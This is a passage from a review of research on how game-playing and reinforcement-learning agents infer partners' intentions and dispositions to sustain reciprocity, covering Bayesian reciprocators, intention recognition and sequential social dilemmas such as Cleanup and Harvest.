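When h = 1, the agent forgives a defection only if p is above 1 − ε, as before. When h = 5, ε = 0.1 and p = 0.907 (the value the agents had learned by round 500 when playing each other), p⁵ is 0.614 and the odds p⁵/(1 − p⁵) are 1.59. The formula gives ½ × (5 + 0.46/2.20) = 2.6, so k* is 2. The probability that the partner meant well throughout is 93% after two defections in five rounds and 15% after three.

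The formula is generous because it covers only partners who always mean to cooperate or always mean to defect. If the partner decided afresh in each round, with a 90.7% chance of meaning to cooperate, the probability that two defections were both errors would be only about 27%. Mahadew and Shock defend the simplification by arguing that play tends to settle into lasting cooperation or lasting defection. This is plausible for two agents that respond to each other, but it does not cover a partner who occasionally defects on purpose.

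### Results against fixed strategies

Mahadew and Shock ran each pairing 30 times for 5,000 rounds. They report that the agent that inferred intentions did better against tit-for-tat than the simpler one across the range of error rates, although the two converged at 25%. But the advantage looks small. In the shorter runs used to choose the agents' settings, the chosen versions both averaged 2.57 points per round at a 10% error rate, and achieved mutual cooperation in 63% and 57% of rounds.

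The first agent also has an advantage in this comparison because only it knows the true error rate. Mahadew and Shock argue that the simpler agent could not use this information without a way to represent intentions. But they acknowledge that an agent would recover much of the benefit just by starting with suitable expectations about errors.

Against win-stay-lose-shift, mutual cooperation broke down at every error rate above zero, but both agents still scored well because they had learned to exploit the strategy. Always defecting against it scores 5 and 1 alternately, an average of 3, which is the same as mutual cooperation. The simpler agent scored slightly higher because the other agent's more charitable expectations made it slower to start exploiting the strategy. The result may depend on the payoffs, since in the helping game the same exploitation would average 1.5, less than the 2 from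 mutual help.

Inferring intentions also mattered less in the stag hunt, a game in which each player scores more from mutual cooperation than from defecting against a cooperator. A player who expects their partner to cooperate has no reason to defect, so knowing whether a past defection was an attempt at exploitation matters less.

### Why two forgiving agents can fail together

When two copies of the intention-inferring agent played each other, they cooperated more often than two simpler agents did at a 5% error rate and about as often at 10%. Between 10% and 15%, their cooperation collapsed and their scores fell below those of the simpler agents, whose cooperation declined gradually. The last column of the table shows how often both moves would be cooperative if both agents always meant to cooperate.

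| Error rate ε | Learned value of p | p⁵ | Rounds with mutual cooperation | Maximum that errors allow, (1 − ε)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.954 | 0.79 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.10 | 0.907 | 0.61 | 60% | 81% |
| 0.15 | 0.761 | 0.26 | 25% | 72% |

According to the formula, the agents could still forgive two defections in five rounds at all three error rates. But p⁵, the probability that the partner will mean to cooperate for five rounds in a row, falls well below one half at the highest error rate. Mahadew and Shock conclude that the agents retaliated because their partners really had become hostile, not because the agents could no longer recognise errors. However, p⁵ alone does not explain how the hostility began, since the agents learned p from the same games in which cooperation was breaking down.

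The breakdown can start when both agents mean well:

1. A means to cooperate, but an error turns the move into a defection. A's intention has not changed, and B may forgive a single failure.
2. More errors follow, or B's estimate of p happens to be low. B now thinks it more likely that A meant to defect, and B decides to defect.
3. A sees B's defection and concludes that it was deliberate. This time the conclusion is correct.
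4. A retaliates, and B correctly concludes that A's defection was deliberate too.
5. Both agents add these defections to their counts. Their estimates of p fall, so they are less likely to forgive the next error.

Once the agents have stopped cooperating with each other, their own expectations make it hard to start again. At a 10% error rate, an agent judging a single defection forgives it only if p is above 0.9. The learned value of p was 0.907 after both had meant to cooperate, but 0.811 after both had meant to defect, and 0.866 or 0.619 after only one had meant to cooperate. So one mistaken inference can start a conflict in which every later inference is accurate.

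Tit-for-tat interrupts this process because it has no beliefs that an error could change. When the agent cooperates again, tit-for-tat cooperates in the next round unless there is another error, and the agent's estimate of p recovers. Two learning agents lack this stability because each assumes its partner's policy is fixed, while both policies are changing in response to each other.

Slower learning helps agents cooperate despite errors. In the runs used to choose settings, with a 5% error rate, two intention-inferring agents that planned five rounds ahead both cooperated in 82% of rounds if they updated their expectations every 50 rounds, but in only 16% if they updated every 5. The figures for the simpler agents, with the same planning horizon, were 62% and 16%. At this error rate, the speed of learning made a larger difference than the ability to represent intentions.

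Initial expectations matter even more when errors are common. Mahadew and Shock repeated the experiment with agents that initially expected their partner to reciprocate and with agents that initially expected defection. At a 5% error rate, all the versions achieved mutual cooperation in at least 79% of rounds. At 15%, mutual cooperation fell to 14% of rounds for agents that expected defection and 26% for those with no initial opinion, but agents that expected reciprocity reached 71%, almost the maximum that errors allow. Whether these agents could forgive each other's mistakes therefore depended largely on what they had initially assumed about their partner.

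## Inferring what kind of partner one has

An intended move matters for one round, but a disposition shapes every move a partner makes, so evidence about it builds up over a game. An agent that has worked out its partner's disposition can also predict what the partner will do in new situations.

### Combining trust with past moves

Han, Pereira and Santos (2011), in *Intention Recognition Promotes The Emergence of Cooperation*, designed an agent that infers what kind of partner it has in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They say the agent recognises its partner's "intention", but they define this as the partner's type, meaning how cooperative the partner generally is towards the agent, which is a disposition rather than an intended move.

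Suppose B is such an agent and remembers the last M rounds. B estimates A's disposition with a Bayesian network, a chain of quantities in which each affects the probability of the next:

1. The more often B has helped, the more A trusts B. Once M rounds have passed, the probability that A trusts B is the share of those rounds in which B helped.
2. If A trusts B, A is cooperative with probability h. If not, the probability is 1 − h. Han and colleagues call h the agent's optimism and assume that it is at least 1/2.
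3. B weighs these probabilities against A's record. The weight for a cooperative A is the share of remembered rounds in which A helped, and the weight against is the share in which A did not.

B helps if A is at least as likely to be cooperative as not. This simplifies to

(2h − 1)P + Q ≥ 0,

where P is the number of remembered rounds in which B helped minus the number in which B did not, and Q is the same difference for A.

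With h = 0.75 and a memory of five rounds, if B has helped in all five, P is 5 and B helps again as long as Q is at least −2.5. If A has failed three times, Q = 2 − 3 = −1, so B thinks A is 67% likely to be cooperative and still helps. After four failures, Q is −3, the probability falls to 43%, and B stops helping.

| Rounds in which B helped, out of five | Rounds in which A must have helped for B to help again |
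|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | At least 2 |
| 2 or 3 | At least 3 |
| 0 or 1 | At least 4 |

B is stricter after refusing to help, because A then has less reason to trust B and is more likely to refuse too. Han and colleagues show that a higher h makes B more patient with a partner who has been cooperative, but slower to respond when a hostile partner starts to help. They suggest that optimism should start low and rise during the game, because otherwise an early error can create a bad impression that is hard to undo.

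The weights in the third step are only a rough substitute for probabilities because they ignore the error rate. B would excuse the same three failures whether errors affected one move in ten or one in a thousand.

Han and colleagues calculated how the strategy would fare in a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever earns more and occasionally switch strategies at random. Games lasted ten rounds on average, and the agents remembered only two. The table shows how much of the time the whole population used each strategy when its only rivals were always helping and never helping.

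| | Benefit/cost 2, 1% errors, weaker selection | Benefit/cost 3, 10% errors, stronger selection |
|---|---|---|
| Intention recognition | 68% | 91% |
| Tit-for-tat | 54% | 10% |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 4% | 0% |

Selection is stronger when players are more sensitive to differences in payoff. Intention recognisers do well partly because they overlook a single failure by a partner who has been helping, whereas a tit-for-tat player retaliates at once.

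The 91% is probably too high. The payoff formulas leave out terms in ε², which matter when errors are common. At a 10% error rate, the formulas give two intention recognisers 1.85 per round in the helping game, but even two players who always meant to help would average only 1.80. However, Han and colleagues also put all five strategies in one population and used simulated games to find what the conditional strategies earn against each other. The intention recognisers still prevailed most of the time.

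### Exploiting partners who always help

An agent that recognises a generous partner can reward the generosity or take advantage of it. In *Corpus-based Intention Recognition in Cooperation Dilemmas*, Han, Pereira and Santos describe a later agent that learns from example games played by four strategies: always helping, never helping, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift. It finds the strategy that best matches its partner's moves, then chooses the move that earned the most against that strategy in the examples.

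When there are no errors, this agent helps in the first round. If its partner defects in that round, the agent defects from then on. If its partner helps in the first two rounds, the agent does too, but it then assumes that the partner always helps, so it defects in the third round. A tit-for-tat player retaliates, which corrects this assumption, and the two soon return to cooperation. If the partner does always help, the agent defects for the rest of the game. Over ten rounds of the helping game, the agent then earns 28 and its partner loses 4. Two such agents earn 18 each, only 2 less than if they had helped in every round.

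Han and colleagues attribute the agent's success partly to this "unshameful exploitation of unconditional cooperators". The exploitation also protects cooperation in the population. When nobody defects, players who always help earn as much as tit-for-tat players, so their numbers can grow by chance until players who never help can take over. Conditional cooperators that exploit the unconditional ones stop this growth.

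At a 5% error rate, the agent correctly identified 99.9% of partners who never helped, 86% of those who always helped and 82% of tit-for-tat players, but only 58% of win-stay-lose-shift players. At this error rate, win-stay-lose-shift replaced the agent's strategy as the most common when selection was strong. The same happened at a lower error rate when recognising a partner's strategy reduced the agent's payoff too much.

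### Valuing a partner who is like oneself

Both of these agents use a rule or a set of examples made for one game. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) set out to build an agent that could cooperate in games it had never seen. Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict behaviour by inferring beliefs, desires and intentions. Their agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, infers what its partner values and uses this to decide how much to value the partner's payoff.

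In a game with two players, its utility is

own payoff + (partner's payoff) × (belief that the partner has the same utility function).

The definition of a Bayesian Reciprocator is circular, because an agent with the same utility function also values others only if they share that function. The agent values its partner's payoff as much as its own if it is certain that the partner is also a Bayesian Reciprocator, and cares only about its own payoff if it is certain that the partner is not.

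In the helping game, if B believes with probability q that A is a Bayesian Reciprocator, helping has a utility of −1 + 3q and not helping has a utility of 0. B therefore helps when

q > 1/3.

With a general cost c and benefit b, the condition is q > c/b. As B grows more confident in A, B will accept a higher cost for the same benefit. B does not consider whether A will return the help, because the utility function covers only the current choice.

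The agent initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to a new partner being of its own type and divides the rest equally among the other types it considers. The main simulations include two other types: selfish players, which value only their own payoff, and altruists, which always value everyone's payoff as much as their own. A Bayesian Reciprocator therefore starts the helping game by helping.

### What a refusal reveals

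After each of A's moves, B works out how likely each type would have been to make it, allowing for errors, and updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule. Suppose that the players take turns, that errors reverse one move in ten, and that A moves first and refuses to help. A selfish A would do this 90% of the time. An altruist or a Bayesian Reciprocator would have meant to help, so each would refuse only 10% of the time, by accident. The probability that A is a Bayesian Reciprocator is now

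(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9) = 0.17.

This is below 1/3, so B refuses too.

Suppose B moved first and refused, and A then refused. By the same calculation, A would have put the probability that B is a Bayesian Reciprocator at 0.17. A Bayesian Reciprocator in A's position would therefore intend to refuse, as a selfish player would, and only an altruist would intend to help. A's refusal thus raises B's belief that A is a Bayesian Reciprocator from 0.5 to 0.64.

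| A's move | Bayesian Reciprocator | Altruist | Selfish player | What B means to do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Help |
| Refuses on the first move | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.75 | Refuse |
| Refuses after B has refused | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.32 | Help |
| Helps on the first move | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 | Help |
| Helps after B has refused | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.08 | Refuse |

Given the same history, Han and colleagues' first agent expects hostility because of its own refusal, so it becomes less willing to help. The Bayesian Reciprocator instead treats its own refusal as an excuse for A's refusal.

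This lets two Bayesian Reciprocators recover from a mistake:

1. B means to help on the first move but fails. A's belief that B is a Bayesian Reciprocator falls to 0.17, so A refuses.
2. B sees that A had a good reason to refuse. B's belief about A rises to 0.64, so B helps.
3. A knows that a Bayesian Reciprocator would have helped at this point and a selfish player would not. A's belief about B returns to 0.50, and A helps.

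Two tit-for-tat players taking turns would have kept refusing until another error occurred. If A had been selfish, B would have wasted one act of help. A's next refusal would have reduced B's belief to 0.18, and B would have stopped helping.

B is also more forgiving if A has helped before. If A helps once and then refuses, B's belief is still 0.50 and B helps again. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues note that the agent is less likely to forgive an error early in a relationship than later, when it has more evidence about its partner.

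### Avoiding an endless regress

To interpret A's refusal, B had to know what A believed about B. But A's belief depended on how A had interpreted B's earlier moves, which depended on what A thought B believed about A, and so on. *Game Theory of Mind* (Yoshida, Dolan and Friston, 2008) describes this as an infinite regress that arises when each player tries to infer the other's goals.

A common solution is to stop the recursion after a fixed number of levels. The simplest player does not learn about others, the next models others as that simple player, and so on. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues object that this approximation makes beliefs unstable and that the number of models grows exponentially with the number of levels.

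They instead use what both players have seen. B assumes that A's beliefs about B are those an outsider would form after seeing every move that both A and B saw, and A makes the same assumption about B. The two players therefore need only one shared set of beliefs about each player, which they update after every move. In the example, B could use this shared set to find that A's belief about B had fallen to 0.17.

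The record leaves out what only one player knows. B knew that the first refusal was a mistake, but A did not, so B was right to ignore that knowledge when predicting A's response.

With more than two players, each agent needs a separate record for every group that has seen the same moves. According to Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, the number of records grows linearly with the number of players if all interactions are private or all are public. If different groups see different moves, there can be as many as 2ᴺ records for N players, or 1,024 for ten.

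### Evolutionary simulations

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the agent in a "Game Generator" that presents a new choice in every round. One player can accept a loss to give someone else a larger gain, or do nothing, and the losses, gains and number of options vary at random. Tit-for-tat cannot play because the game doesn't identify any option as cooperation. In a population of ten, players tended to copy the types that earned the most.

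In one set of simulations, the same players met repeatedly and nobody else saw their moves. In another, players never met the same partner twice but could observe how others behaved, so they could help those who had treated other players well. The table shows when Bayesian Reciprocators outcompeted selfish players.

| What varied | Condition for Bayesian Reciprocators to prevail |
|---|---|
| Rounds with the same partner, at a 2.5% error rate | At least 3 |
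| Execution errors, with nine rounds per partner | Below 30% |
| Observation errors, with one meeting per pair and all moves public | Below about 7.5% |

When errors were more frequent, players needed more rounds to identify each other. When players met only once, cooperation could survive execution error rates above 20% if they could observe enough of each other's moves.

Cooperation starts more easily in the Game Generator than in the helping game. With the average cost set to 1, about 37% of the options cost the giver nothing, so a Bayesian Reciprocator will help even if it thinks its partner is very unlikely to share its type.

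Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared the Bayesian Reciprocator in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with standard strategies, including tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift, Forgiver and a strategy designed to extort a larger share than its partner. Without the Bayesian Reciprocator, the most successful cooperative strategy was win-stay-lose-shift when players moved simultaneously and Forgiver when they took turns. When errors were common, games were short or the benefit of help was low, players who never helped replaced both.

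The Bayesian Reciprocator was the most common type under nearly all the conditions in which cooperation survived, in both versions of the game with the same settings. The standard cooperative strategies broke down completely once the error rate exceeded 10%, but the Bayesian Reciprocator still prevailed at two to three times that rate.

This comparison favours the Bayesian Reciprocator because it uses the true error rate in its calculations and has a model of every rival in the tournament. Generous tit-for-tat always forgave 66% of defections, although the highest safe rate of forgiveness falls as errors become more common. A version that adjusted its generosity to the conditions would have been a stronger rival.

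### Partners who are not on the list

An agent using Bayes' rule can only divide probability among the types it considers. If a partner's true type is missing, the agent will settle on whichever wrong type fits best. For example, the agent in *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind* (Qi and Vul, 2020) assumes that each partner gives a fixed weight to the agent's payoff, which is positive for an altruist, zero for a selfish player and negative for a spiteful one. The agent estimates this weight from the partner's choices. Because the weight is fixed, the agent cannot represent a partner whose generosity depends on how the agent behaves.

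When a selfish version of this agent played against a tit-for-tat partner in prisoner's dilemmas with varying payoffs, it concluded that its partner was selfish. The partner was only copying the agent's defections, but the agent took them as evidence of a fixed trait. In a wider set of games where both players faced the same payoffs, the agent did worse against tit-for-tat, and against others like itself, than a selfish agent that made no inferences. Qi and Vul attribute this mainly to the agent's wrong model of those partners.

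But an imperfect model can still be useful. When the payoffs could also differ between the players, the selfish agent that made inferences came to dominate the simulated population, while tit-for-tat did no better than choosing at random. In Han and colleagues' later model, two copies of the agent misidentify each other as win-stay-lose-shift players but still cooperate, because the agent cooperates with win-stay-lose-shift players after mutual help.

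Partners that learn pose a particular problem because their behaviour changes. Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games*, study an agent that estimates how likely its partner is to help after being helped and after being refused help. The agent then adopts the strategy its partner most probably has, whereas tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move. In their game, helping gives the partner ten times what the helper loses when a shared resource is in good condition, but only twice what the helper loses when the resource is depleted. Any defection depletes the resource.

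The agent can learn a partner's strategy if that strategy is fixed, but two copies of the agent never settle on correct beliefs about each other, because each wrongly assumes the other's strategy is fixed. The same assumption contributed to the collapse of cooperation between Mahadew and Shock's learning agents. Patra and colleagues found that two Bayesian tit-for-tat players occasionally defect on each other, which lowers their payoffs.

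As a result, the strategy could resist players who never help but not players who always help. In the long run, players who always help can spread, and players who never help can then replace them. Patra and colleagues found that introducing Bayesian tit-for-tat increased cooperation in a population that began with nobody helping. But they had excluded every rival that used tit-for-tat or always helped while the resource was in good condition, including the strategies most likely to displace Bayesian tit-for-tat.

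The Bayesian Reciprocator avoids this problem with partners of its own type because it includes that type among the possibilities and expects such partners to change their behaviour as their beliefs change. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that future agents could also learn new types from experience, but did not test this.

### Impostors

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that the agent's behaviour is a signal that "cannot be faked or imitated without adopting it". This is true of the selfish players in their simulations, who consider only their payoff from the current choice and so never help when doing so lowers it. But a selfish player who thinks ahead might help now to get a higher payoff later.

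The helping game shows how much such a player could gain. Suppose A alternates between helping and refusing, starting with help, while B considers only the three types above. A's help makes it less likely that A is selfish, and the refusal makes it more likely by the same factor. After each pair of moves, B's belief that A is a Bayesian Reciprocator returns to 0.50. Since this belief never falls below 1/3, B helps every time.

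If no errors actually occur, A receives 3 in every round and loses 1 in every second round, for an average of 2.5, while B averages only 0.5. Each would average 2 if both always helped. The result is the same for any assumed error rate below one half, because the two updates cancel out.

B could detect this pattern if it considered players who alternate, but an impostor could then choose a less obvious pattern. The tournament included the extortion strategy, but the Bayesian Reciprocator already had a model of it, so the simulations do not show how the agent would fare against a far-sighted impostor it had not anticipated.

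### Concern only for one's own kind

In the last row of the earlier table, A has helped B even though B had refused. B refuses again because it has concluded that A is probably an altruist, and the Bayesian Reciprocator gives no weight to an altruist's payoff. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the agent a "parochial cooperator" for this reason.

People in Levine's model favour anyone who is generous, but the Bayesian Reciprocator is generous only to those who are generous on the same conditions as it is. As long as both players help, it has difficulty telling an altruist from another Bayesian Reciprocator, so the altruist may receive help for some time. It learns faster when it can watch the altruist interact with others, because an altruist also helps players whom everyone knows to be selfish.

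The formula treats other kinds of reciprocators in the same way. If B becomes certain that A is a tit-for-tat player, B stops caring about A's payoff and refuses to help, even though A would have returned the help. Identifying A correctly can therefore end cooperation that would have kept benefiting both players. Han and colleagues' later agent does cooperate with tit-for-tat players, because it chooses moves for their long-term payoff.

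This narrow concern may help the agent succeed in evolution, since exploiting altruists keeps them from spreading and allowing selfish players to thrive. It would be less appealing in an agent meant to cooperate with people, who may mean well but value others differently.

### When players have seen different things

An execution error is visible to everyone who sees the move, but an observation error gives players different evidence without their knowing it. Suppose A helps B, but a third player, C, sees a refusal. C now thinks A is probably selfish and assumes that B thinks so too. When B later helps A, C sees someone helping a selfish player and concludes that B is probably an altruist. C may then refuse to help either. This helps explain why the Bayesian Reciprocator tolerates far fewer observation errors than execution errors.

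Players who cannot rely on shared observations have to guess what others believe, and experiments suggest that people reason only a few levels deep when they do this. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) asked in *Theory of Mind* whether evolution might favour this limit. In *Evolution of a theory of mind*, Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024) studied the question using the centipede game, where two players take turns deciding whether to take most of a pot of money or let it grow.

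In the four-turn version, the pot starts at 0.50 and doubles whenever a player waits. A player who takes gets 80% of the pot and ends the game. The first player can take 0.40 immediately, but gets only 0.20 after waiting if the second player takes on the next turn. If both always wait, the first player ends with 6.40 and the second with 1.60. Backward induction implies that the first player should take at once, but in most experiments, play ends between a third and two-thirds of the way through.

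Each player in the model begins with a belief about when others would take and reasons k levels beyond it. Suppose a player starts with turn 3 and has k = 2. The player imagines a partner who expects a take on turn 3 and so plans to take on turn 2. To take first, the player plans to take on turn 1. Each level also has some probability of a reasoning error, which moves the planned take one turn earlier or later.

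Lenaerts and colleagues let these strategies evolve in a population of 500 and chose the error rate and strength of selection that best matched human play. The most common depth of reasoning was k = 2, and depths above 3 were the rarest, although deeper reasoning carried no penalty. Players also became optimistic, initially expecting others to wait longer than they actually did. When the rate of reasoning errors exceeded about 12%, selection favoured players who began by assuming that nobody would ever take and reasoned three levels from there. These players took about halfway through the game, so they shared a larger pot than players who took at once.

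So cooperation may not always require accurate beliefs about one's partner. But these players never revise their beliefs and play each game only once, so the model does not show whether they would stay optimistic after repeated disappointment. The result also depends on how players reason. In the version that fitted human play best, players kept their earlier plan unless taking sooner would pay more. In two other versions, selection favoured players who reasoned one level deep or not at all, and when it was strong, everyone took immediately. The optimism also disappeared when the pot stayed the same size, since players then had much less to gain by waiting.

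## Reciprocity in reinforcement-learning agents

In the games so far, an agent could help with a single move. But helping often takes many small actions, none of which does any good by itself. Someone who cleans a shared river has to walk to it, remove the waste and walk back, and the benefit may come much later and go mostly to other people. An agent therefore has to learn how to help as well as when, and its partner has to tell from a series of movements whether it is helping.

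Computer scientists study this problem with reinforcement learning. An agent tries actions in a simulated world, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, and its return is the total reward it goes on to collect, with later rewards counting for less. Researchers call a social dilemma that lasts for many steps a "sequential social dilemma", although the players usually act at the same time in each step.

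*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) defines an intertemporal social dilemma as one in which a group does better if everyone follows a cooperative policy than if everyone follows a selfish one, but each individual earns most over a short enough period by being selfish. Learning is difficult in these dilemmas because the harm from a selfish action appears long after the reward.

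Most of the work below uses versions of three games. The last column gives a simple score for how well an agent treats others.

| Game | Rewards | Effect on others | Hand-built score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins (2 players) | 1 for any coin | Taking a coin of the partner's colour costs the partner 2 | −1 for each of the partner's coins taken |
| Cleanup (5 players) | 1 for each apple | Apples grow only if someone removes waste from a river | 1 for each removal of waste |
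| Harvest (5 players) | 1 for each apple | Apples regrow faster near other apples, and never in an area that players have stripped | Number of apples near the one eaten, up to 3 |

In Coins, leaving the partner's coin alone costs 1 and saves the partner 2, so it resembles the helping game with a smaller benefit.

### Imitators and a selfish learner

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained two kinds of agent together. An "innovator" learns only from its own rewards. An "imitator" receives the same rewards from the game, but pays a penalty for treating others better or worse than the innovator does. The penalty is proportional to

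(imitator's niceness − innovator's niceness)².

Niceness is a running total of scores for an agent's actions. Each action loses 5% of its weight at every step, so it counts half as much after about 14 steps. This lets the imitator retaliate quickly and also forgive.

The innovator learns to be nice without ever being rewarded for it, because imitators soon copy its selfishness, which lowers its own rewards. This works only if the imitators respond within the same game. If they came to resemble the innovator only over many games, the innovator would not learn that its behaviour had caused theirs.

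One version of the imitator uses the hand-built scores. The other uses a "niceness network", which learns to estimate how the innovator's actions affect the imitator's return:

niceness of an action = imitator's expected return after the action − imitator's expected return before knowing the action.

The network learns from the innovator's situations and actions, and from the imitator's rewards. To rate its own behaviour, the imitator feeds its actions into the network as if they were the innovator's. The two agents must therefore have the same possible actions, observations and payoffs. The network's estimates are also poor for actions that the innovator rarely takes, so a further penalty discourages the imitator from taking them.

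### What the imitators achieved

Groups with either kind of imitator earned more than groups of purely selfish learners in all three games. In Cleanup, where one innovator played with four imitators, the innovator periodically went to clean the river and several imitators joined it. In Harvest, Eccles and colleagues measured how far into the game the average apple was eaten, as a fraction of the game's length. Perfectly even harvesting would give 0.5, but selfish learners ended at 0.1 because they stripped the area early. Groups with imitators also overharvested for a time, then recovered.

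Cooperation depended on the imitators' continued presence. When Eccles and colleagues put several copies of a trained Cleanup innovator together without imitators and let them keep learning, the copies soon stopped cleaning. Imitators that copied the innovator's typical actions but did not match its niceness did no better than selfish agents.

The niceness network produced weaker reciprocity than the hand-built score. Eccles and colleagues trained another network to predict the agents' actions in Cleanup and used the strength of its internal connections to measure influence. The innovator's influence on the imitators was 0.97 with the hand-built score and 0.35 with the niceness network. Influence between selfish agents was 0.27.

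Neither version did as well in Coins as approximate Markov tit-for-tat, an earlier method that Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) introduced in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. That agent learns one cooperative and one selfish policy, then keeps a running estimate of how much its partner gains by departing from the cooperative policy. When the total passes a threshold, the agent plays selfishly for long enough to cancel the gain. Eccles and colleagues think these abrupt switches give the partner a clearer learning signal than gradual matching does. But the method needs a good model of the game, and a single cooperative policy may not exist in games like Cleanup, where some players should clean while others eat.

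### Niceness compared with kindness

A niceness score resembles kindness, which compares what an agent believes it is giving with what it could have given. But the niceness network compares an action with what the innovator usually does, and it uses the imitator's estimate of the action's effect instead of the innovator's belief about that effect.

The helping game shows the first difference. If A helps with probability p and only the immediate payoff counts, B expects 3p from A's move, so helping has a niceness of 3 − 3p and refusing has a niceness of −3p. A's help scores 1.5 if A helps half the time, but 0 if A always helps, because B already expected it. This isn't a problem in Eccles and colleagues' design, because B rates its own moves against the same baseline, which cancels when B subtracts one score from the other.

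Whether the network learns from executed or chosen moves matters when A helps by accident or tries to help and fails. If it learns from executed moves, an accidental favour gets the same score as a deliberate one, and a failed attempt to help gets the same score as a refusal. If it learns from chosen moves, it scores each choice by its average outcome. When one move in ten goes wrong, an attempt to help is worth 2.7 to B and an attempt to refuse is worth 0.3, whatever happens on this occasion.

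Eccles and colleagues' network receives the innovator's chosen actions, so it can disregard bad luck that follows a helpful choice. However, it does not estimate what the innovator expected or wanted, so it attributes no motive. An innovator that cleans the river to get more apples for itself gets the same score as one that cleans it for the group. In fact, all the innovators are selfish by design, so they help only for their own benefit.

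Reputation systems can also ignore intentions. In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) study learning agents that decide whether to help another agent based on its reputation. Observers judge the executed move, so an agent that meant to help but failed gets the same reputation as one that refused.

### Expected effects and actual outcomes

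*Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) compares responding to the expected effects of a partner's actions with responding to outcomes. Its "consequentialist" agent ignores its partner's actions and cooperates as long as its own total reward stays above a threshold. The paper calls approximate Markov tit-for-tat "intention-based" because that strategy evaluates an action by the consequences expected at the time.

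The two agents played a version of the video game Pong in which a player who scored a point gained 1 and the opponent lost 2. In a risky version, the opponent had a one-in-ten chance of losing 20 and otherwise lost nothing, so the expected loss was the same. The table shows how much worse each agent did than a selfish player would have against a selfish opponent, and how much more its partner gained by cooperating than by being selfish.

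| | Loss to a selfish player | Partner's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist, ordinary Pong | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Consequentialist, risky Pong | 12.2 | −5.7 |
| Tit-for-tat, ordinary Pong | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Tit-for-tat, risky Pong | 3.1 | 2.5 |

In the risky version, the partner's selfishness often had not yet harmed the consequentialist agent, so the agent kept cooperating and the partner gained by being selfish. The agent that judged expected effects avoided this problem, and it would also excuse someone who chose a fair lottery and had bad luck. But an action's expected effect can differ from what the partner intended, because the partner may have misjudged what the action would do. The consequentialist agent has the advantage of working when players can't see each other's actions.

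### Rewarding an agent for reciprocating

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, built reciprocity into an agent's rewards without asking it to match anyone. Their "Reciprocator" estimates how much each player's action raises or lowers the other's expected return, again compared with that player's usual behaviour. It keeps a balance of what the partner has done for it, minus what it has done for the partner, and receives an extra reward of

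balance × effect of its current action on the partner.

The product is positive when the agent returns help for help or harm for harm. The utility functions of Rabin and of Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger also multiply how kind one player is by how kind the other seems, but in those functions kindness depends on beliefs about intentions.

Suppose both players in the helping game have been helping half the time, and A now helps. B's balance rises by 1.5. The effect on A is 1.5 if B helps back and −1.5 if B refuses, so B's extra reward is 2.25 for helping and −2.25 for refusing. The difference of 4.5 is far more than the 1 unit of reward B loses by helping. But if A always helps, its help adds nothing to B's balance, and B has no extra reason to return it.

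Zhou and colleagues observed this problem in practice. Once an ordinary learner had become predictably cooperative, the Reciprocator began to exploit it. The learner then defected more often, which restored the Reciprocator's incentive to reciprocate, and the cycle repeated.

Cooperation with Reciprocators was nevertheless high on average. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation paid −1 and mutual defection −2, two ordinary learners averaged −1.98. When an ordinary learner played a Reciprocator, the learner averaged −1.06 and the Reciprocator −1.03. In Coins, two Reciprocators earned about 8 each per 32 steps. The method assumes agents can see each other's rewards, which makes effects on the partner much easier to estimate.

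### Predicting how the partner will respond

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) removed this assumption in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*. Their agent learns to predict how its partner will respond to each action the agent could take. It then estimates the partner's return by swapping the two players' places in its estimate of its own return. It learns a cooperative policy by adding the partner's estimated return to its own, and a hostile policy by subtracting it.

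The agent starts with the cooperative policy. If the partner's actions keep leaving it worse off than it would expect to be with a cooperative partner, it switches to the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps. Eccles and colleagues had suggested a similar approach that combines a learned measure of cooperation with clear switches.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents using PPO, a standard learning algorithm, earned a joint payoff of 2 per round out of a possible 6. When a PPO agent played with Morri and colleagues' agent, the joint payoff reached 5.99, even when both were learning from scratch. Without the hostile policy, Morri and colleagues' agent earned only 0.7, while its partner earned 3.7.

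Switching was less useful in a small two-player version of Cleanup. The joint reward averaged 14 for two PPO agents, 16 when a PPO agent played with the switching agent, and 18 when a PPO agent played with an agent that always used the cooperative policy. Each average comes from only five runs, and the results varied too much to rank the three pairings reliably. The switching agent tried to disable its partner about 60,000 times during training, compared with 11,000 attempts when two cooperative agents played each other.

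The agent predicts what its partner will do, but it assumes the partner values the same things it does. It retaliates based on its own losses, so it can't distinguish a selfish partner from a clumsy one.

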